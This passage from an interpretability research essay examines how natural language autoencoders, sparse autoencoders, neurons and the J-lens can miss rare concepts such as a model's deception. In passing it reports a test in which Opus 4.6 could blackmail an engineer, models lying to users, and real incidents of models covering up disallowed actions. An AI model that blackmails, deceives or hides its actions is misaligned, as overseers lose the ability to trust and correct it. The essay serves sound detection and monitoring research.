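About 95% of the text used to train the natural language autoencoders for Claude resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. As with an SAE, training lowers an average error, so a concept rare in the text has little influence on what the verbaliser learns to mention. Descriptions are also limited to about 500 tokens, and any mention of a faint sign of deception has to share that space with the topic, the style and the next few words of the text.

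Bias also enters before the main training, when both parts learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Its instructions ask it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it predicts the next word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. For example, summaries of web text would seldom mention an intention to mislead a user, so the verbaliser may start out unlikely to mention one.

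The descriptions often invent details, but their claims are more reliable when they concern general themes or recur across several tokens. Even an accurate mention of deception needs interpretation. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum. Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

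The absence of a theme from the descriptions doesn't prove much either. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it. Even descriptions of tokens next to those remarks did not mention a test.

A searcher can still use the descriptions to find gaps in a dictionary by generating them for deceptive transcripts, collecting the themes that recur, and looking for a latent that matches each one. If a theme has no match, a dense probe can show whether the activations contain the concept. Generating descriptions for every token is too slow for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so the searcher has to choose which tokens to examine. A random choice could easily miss the few on which the model decides to lie.

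### Individual neurons

Searching a model's own neurons avoids part of the sampling problem, because a poor choice of training text for a sparse autoencoder can't remove a neuron that represents a rare concept.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so a researcher can use it to detect a concept or to steer the model. In open models, neurons were generally better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

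In the same month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire reached a similarly favourable view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finding that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored.

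However, a complete list of neurons is not a complete list of concepts, because a concept could depend on many neurons at once and attention heads also write to the residual stream. A search that examines neurons one at a time could miss deception if the model represents it as a combination of neurons.

The choice of text matters again when someone labels a neuron, as it does for latents. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and a tool called the J-lens.

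Rare uses of a neuron are especially easy to miss. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. If one in a thousand of a neuron's activations belonged to a second mode, a random sample of 20 passages would miss that mode 98% of the time. If a role-play neuron also fired that rarely when the model misled a user, it would usually look like an ordinary role-play neuron in such a sample.

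The description tool can cause similar mistakes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. It often fired just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. A neuron that fires just before a lie could seem just as incoherent if the tool's input leaves out the lie.

The J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at a layer, also has a sampling problem. Researchers compute it by averaging the effects of small changes in activations over many token positions, so common situations count for more than rare ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add a lot of noise. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning,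 but its effect on situations as rare as an assistant's lies is unclear.

### Whether to keep building larger dictionaries

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on understanding models completely by breaking them into interpretable components. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

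Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's output may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, including attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. These reasons explain the urgency but are not evidence that larger dictionaries fail.

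The change weakens one argument for building them. A dictionary that covers nearly everything is most valuable to someone who wants a complete account of a model. Monitoring needs reliable signals for particular behaviours, and an investigation needs good hypotheses about particular transcripts. A smaller dictionary trained on relevant text may be enough for either.

The technical evidence also suggests that width alone won't close the gap. Extra width barely reduced the unpredictable error in the middle layers, and Engels and colleagues expected from extrapolation that some predictable error would remain even at very large widths.

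Still, a larger dictionary is worth trying in cases like Mythos Preview, where the SAE may have been too small. SAEs also take much less compute to run than natural language autoencoders, which write hundreds of tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider their own method infeasible for monitoring every token of a training run, but think SAEs or dense probes might be practical at that scale. When looking for deception, it makes sense to use natural language autoencoders on a few transcripts first, and to train a wider SAE only if the concepts missing from the current one are common enough in the training text for the extra width to help.
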